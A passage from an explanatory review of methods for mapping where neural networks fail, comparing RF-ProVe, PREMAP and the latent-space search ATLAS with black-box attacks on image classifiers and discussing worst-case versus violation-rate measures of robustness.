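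The main tests used controllers for simulated tasks, and the aim was to list the inputs for which a controller chooses a particular action. The same procedure would list failures. These are the results for the hardest task, an aircraft control problem with a target of covering 90% of the region:

| Method | Guarantee for each box | Boxes | Share of the region covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
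| PREMAP | proof | 1,002 | 78.7% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | statistical | 4,929 | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | statistical | 136 | 90.1% | 66 s |

About 0.3% of the points in RF-ProVe's boxes were wrong, within the permitted 0.5%. Without the second check on fresh samples, the error was 3.4%, so the check is worth the extra sampling. A short list is also easier for people to read.

The largest tests had 30 inputs, on artificial data and with a permitted error of 5%. RF-ProVe still covered more than 75% of the region in these tests, but the mathematical guarantee of coverage weakens quickly as inputs are added. If the true boxes are ten times as wide as the finest cell the method can resolve, the theorem guarantees coverage of 0.8ᴺ of the region for N inputs, which is 33% for five inputs and 0.1% for 30.

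Marzari, Bicego and colleagues left out image datasets, arguing that boxes of pixel values have no useful meaning and that the rival methods were already struggling. A more basic obstacle is that failures around ordinary images are often far rarer than one in 20,000 random inputs, and below that rate the first step will usually find no failures to learn from.

### ATLAS: a map made from a few hundred tests

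One way around the obstacle is to search the latent space of an image generator, which has far fewer dimensions than pixel space. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, October 2026) presents such a method, called ATLAS. It chooses each test based on the results of earlier ones, so it needs only the network's outputs and a few hundred queries.

Suppose we want images of a stingray that a network labels a great white shark. ATLAS gives each image a failure score, the score for "shark" minus the highest score for any other class, so every failure scores zero or more. It then works as follows:

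1. It tests some random codes and sets the results aside. With a budget of 650 queries, it uses 112 for this.
2. It fits a statistical model that predicts the failure score at every point from the other codes tested so far, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It fits a second model to the first one's mistakes on the codes set aside, and subtracts the predicted mistake. If the first model tends to predict 0.4 in an area where the true score is −0.2, the correction there is about −0.6.
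4. It chooses four small boxes. Two are in places where the corrected score is near zero, at the edge of an adversarial region, and two are where it expects to be inside one.
5. It tests new codes in these boxes, adds the results to its data and returns to the second step.

The result is a list of failures and a model that predicts which other codes fail, which serves as a map.

Gibson and colleagues checked the map on three standard mathematical functions, using the highest 5% of each function's values as the region to recover. Recall is the share of this region that the finished map correctly includes:

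| Function | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 100 dimensions, no correction | Better of two rivals, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 63.6% | 20.8% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Rastrigin | 51.1% | 18.7% | 0.2% | 14.9% |
| Rosenbrock | 79.4% | 41.0% | 5.3% | 3.6% |

At 100 dimensions, ATLAS therefore missed 59% to 81% of the region, and 39% to 47% of the points it marked as inside the region were outside it. It did better than the two earlier methods, but Gibson and colleagues had tuned some settings for each function. With the same settings for all three functions, its recall on the 100-dimensional Rastrigin function fell to 3.5%, below the better of the earlier two. A region that fills 5% of the space is also quite easy to find, since one random test in twenty lands in it.

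Sampling both edges and interiors was important. On the same Rastrigin function, 91% of queries hit the region when the method tested only interiors, but the map's recall was 0.6% because the method kept returning to places it had already found. Testing only edges gave a recall of 16.2% but almost no hits. Splitting the queries equally between edges and interiors gave a recall of 18.7%, and half of the queries hit the region.

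### 650 queries on image classifiers

For images, Gibson and colleagues compared ATLAS with random codes and with NES and SignHunter, two attacks that also use only a network's outputs. Each method had 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of a true class and a wrong target class. NES and SignHunter normally stop at the first success, but here they kept running and saved every network failure they found.

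The table shows the average number of failures per pair. The figure in brackets is the spacing, which is the average distance from a failure to its nearest neighbour, divided by the average distance between any two failures. A low spacing means the failures form tight clusters.

| Network | ATLAS | NES | SignHunter | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 174 (0.63) | 226 (0.58) | 255 (0.27) | 1 (0.92) |
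| CIFAR-10 | 72 (0.63) | 94 (0.57) | 257 (0.27) | 5 (0.88) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 203 (0.57) | 283 (0.52) | 307 (0.24) | 11 (0.87) |
| ImageNet | 86 (0.65) | 176 (0.63) | 184 (0.31) | 19 (0.93) |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 115 (0.55) | 145 (0.61) | 195 (0.26) | 15 (0.93) |

SignHunter and NES both found more failures than ATLAS on every network. SignHunter found the most, but in tight clusters, so there were probably many near-copies among them. NES spaced its failures about as evenly as ATLAS did but covered a smaller area, with average distances between failures 22% to 41% shorter. ATLAS is apparently better for finding varied failures, and SignHunter for collecting many. A fourth method, BayesOpt, found a single failure faster than ATLAS on all five networks.

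None of these figures shows how much of the adversarial region a method recovered, because nobody knows the full region for a real classifier. Only the random codes give a fair estimate of the violation rate, since the other methods search for failures. Dividing the random results by 650 gives about 0.2% of codes for MNIST, 0.8% for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 2.9% for the ordinary ImageNet network.

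### Nobody checked the classes with human judges

All these counts assume that the generator produced images of the requested class. Gibson and colleagues looked at the images but don't report having other people label them. This is a serious gap because ATLAS used a type of generator called a GAN, and people in Maryam and colleagues' experiment confirmed only 129 of the 432 apparent failures produced by GANs. The searches were different, so that share may not apply here, but the true number of failures could be much lower than the counts in the table.

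The ImageNet results are the most doubtful. Gibson and colleagues say that images the network labelled as goldfish have orange colours and flowing, fin-like shapes, along with petals and feathers. Some of these images may be odd mixtures with no clear class.

They also concluded that the network probably recognises a great white shark by the ocean around it, because every image in the stingray set showed open water. But most pictures of stingrays show water, including those that the network labels correctly. Supporting the conclusion would require changing the background to see whether the label changes too.

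### Choosing a measure before using a network

Someone who expects attackers needs to know the worst case. A low violation rate gives little assurance, because an attacker needs only one failure and can use the gradient of the loss to find it.

Even then, it matters whether the worst case comes from a proof or from a failed attack. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) builds a mathematical theory on this distinction. One part describes where vulnerability exists, using the smallest allowed change that takes each input to the decision boundary. The other describes whether a particular attack can reach that boundary with the information available along its path. Croce and Hein's experiment with rescaled class scores illustrates the difference, because it made a failed attack work without moving any boundary. Huang's theory is about structure and doesn't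 provide a new test.

If inputs vary by chance, the violation rate is more useful. A camera that classifies 30 images a second processes about 2.6 million a day. At a violation rate of one in a million, it would make two or three errors a day, and at one in a billion, about one a year. The accuracy of this calculation depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. Real disturbances such as rain or a dirty lens don't spread evenly over an L∞ ball, and consecutive video frames tend to be misclassified together.

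Marzari, Corsi and colleagues suggest blocking a controller's action whenever its input falls in a listed region, or adding the listed failures to the training data. An operator could also avoid the conditions in which a network fails, such as certain camera angles. But an unlisted area isn't necessarily safe, and at the recall ATLAS reached in 100 dimensions, most of the dangerous area would be unlisted.

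All three measures treat every mistake as equally bad. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) lets the user group the possible outputs by how serious it would be to confuse them. A robot that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign will probably still slow down, while one that mistakes it for a 50 mph sign may not. The paper's verifier can prove that a network never makes the more serious mistake in a region, even if it sometimes makes the less serious one.
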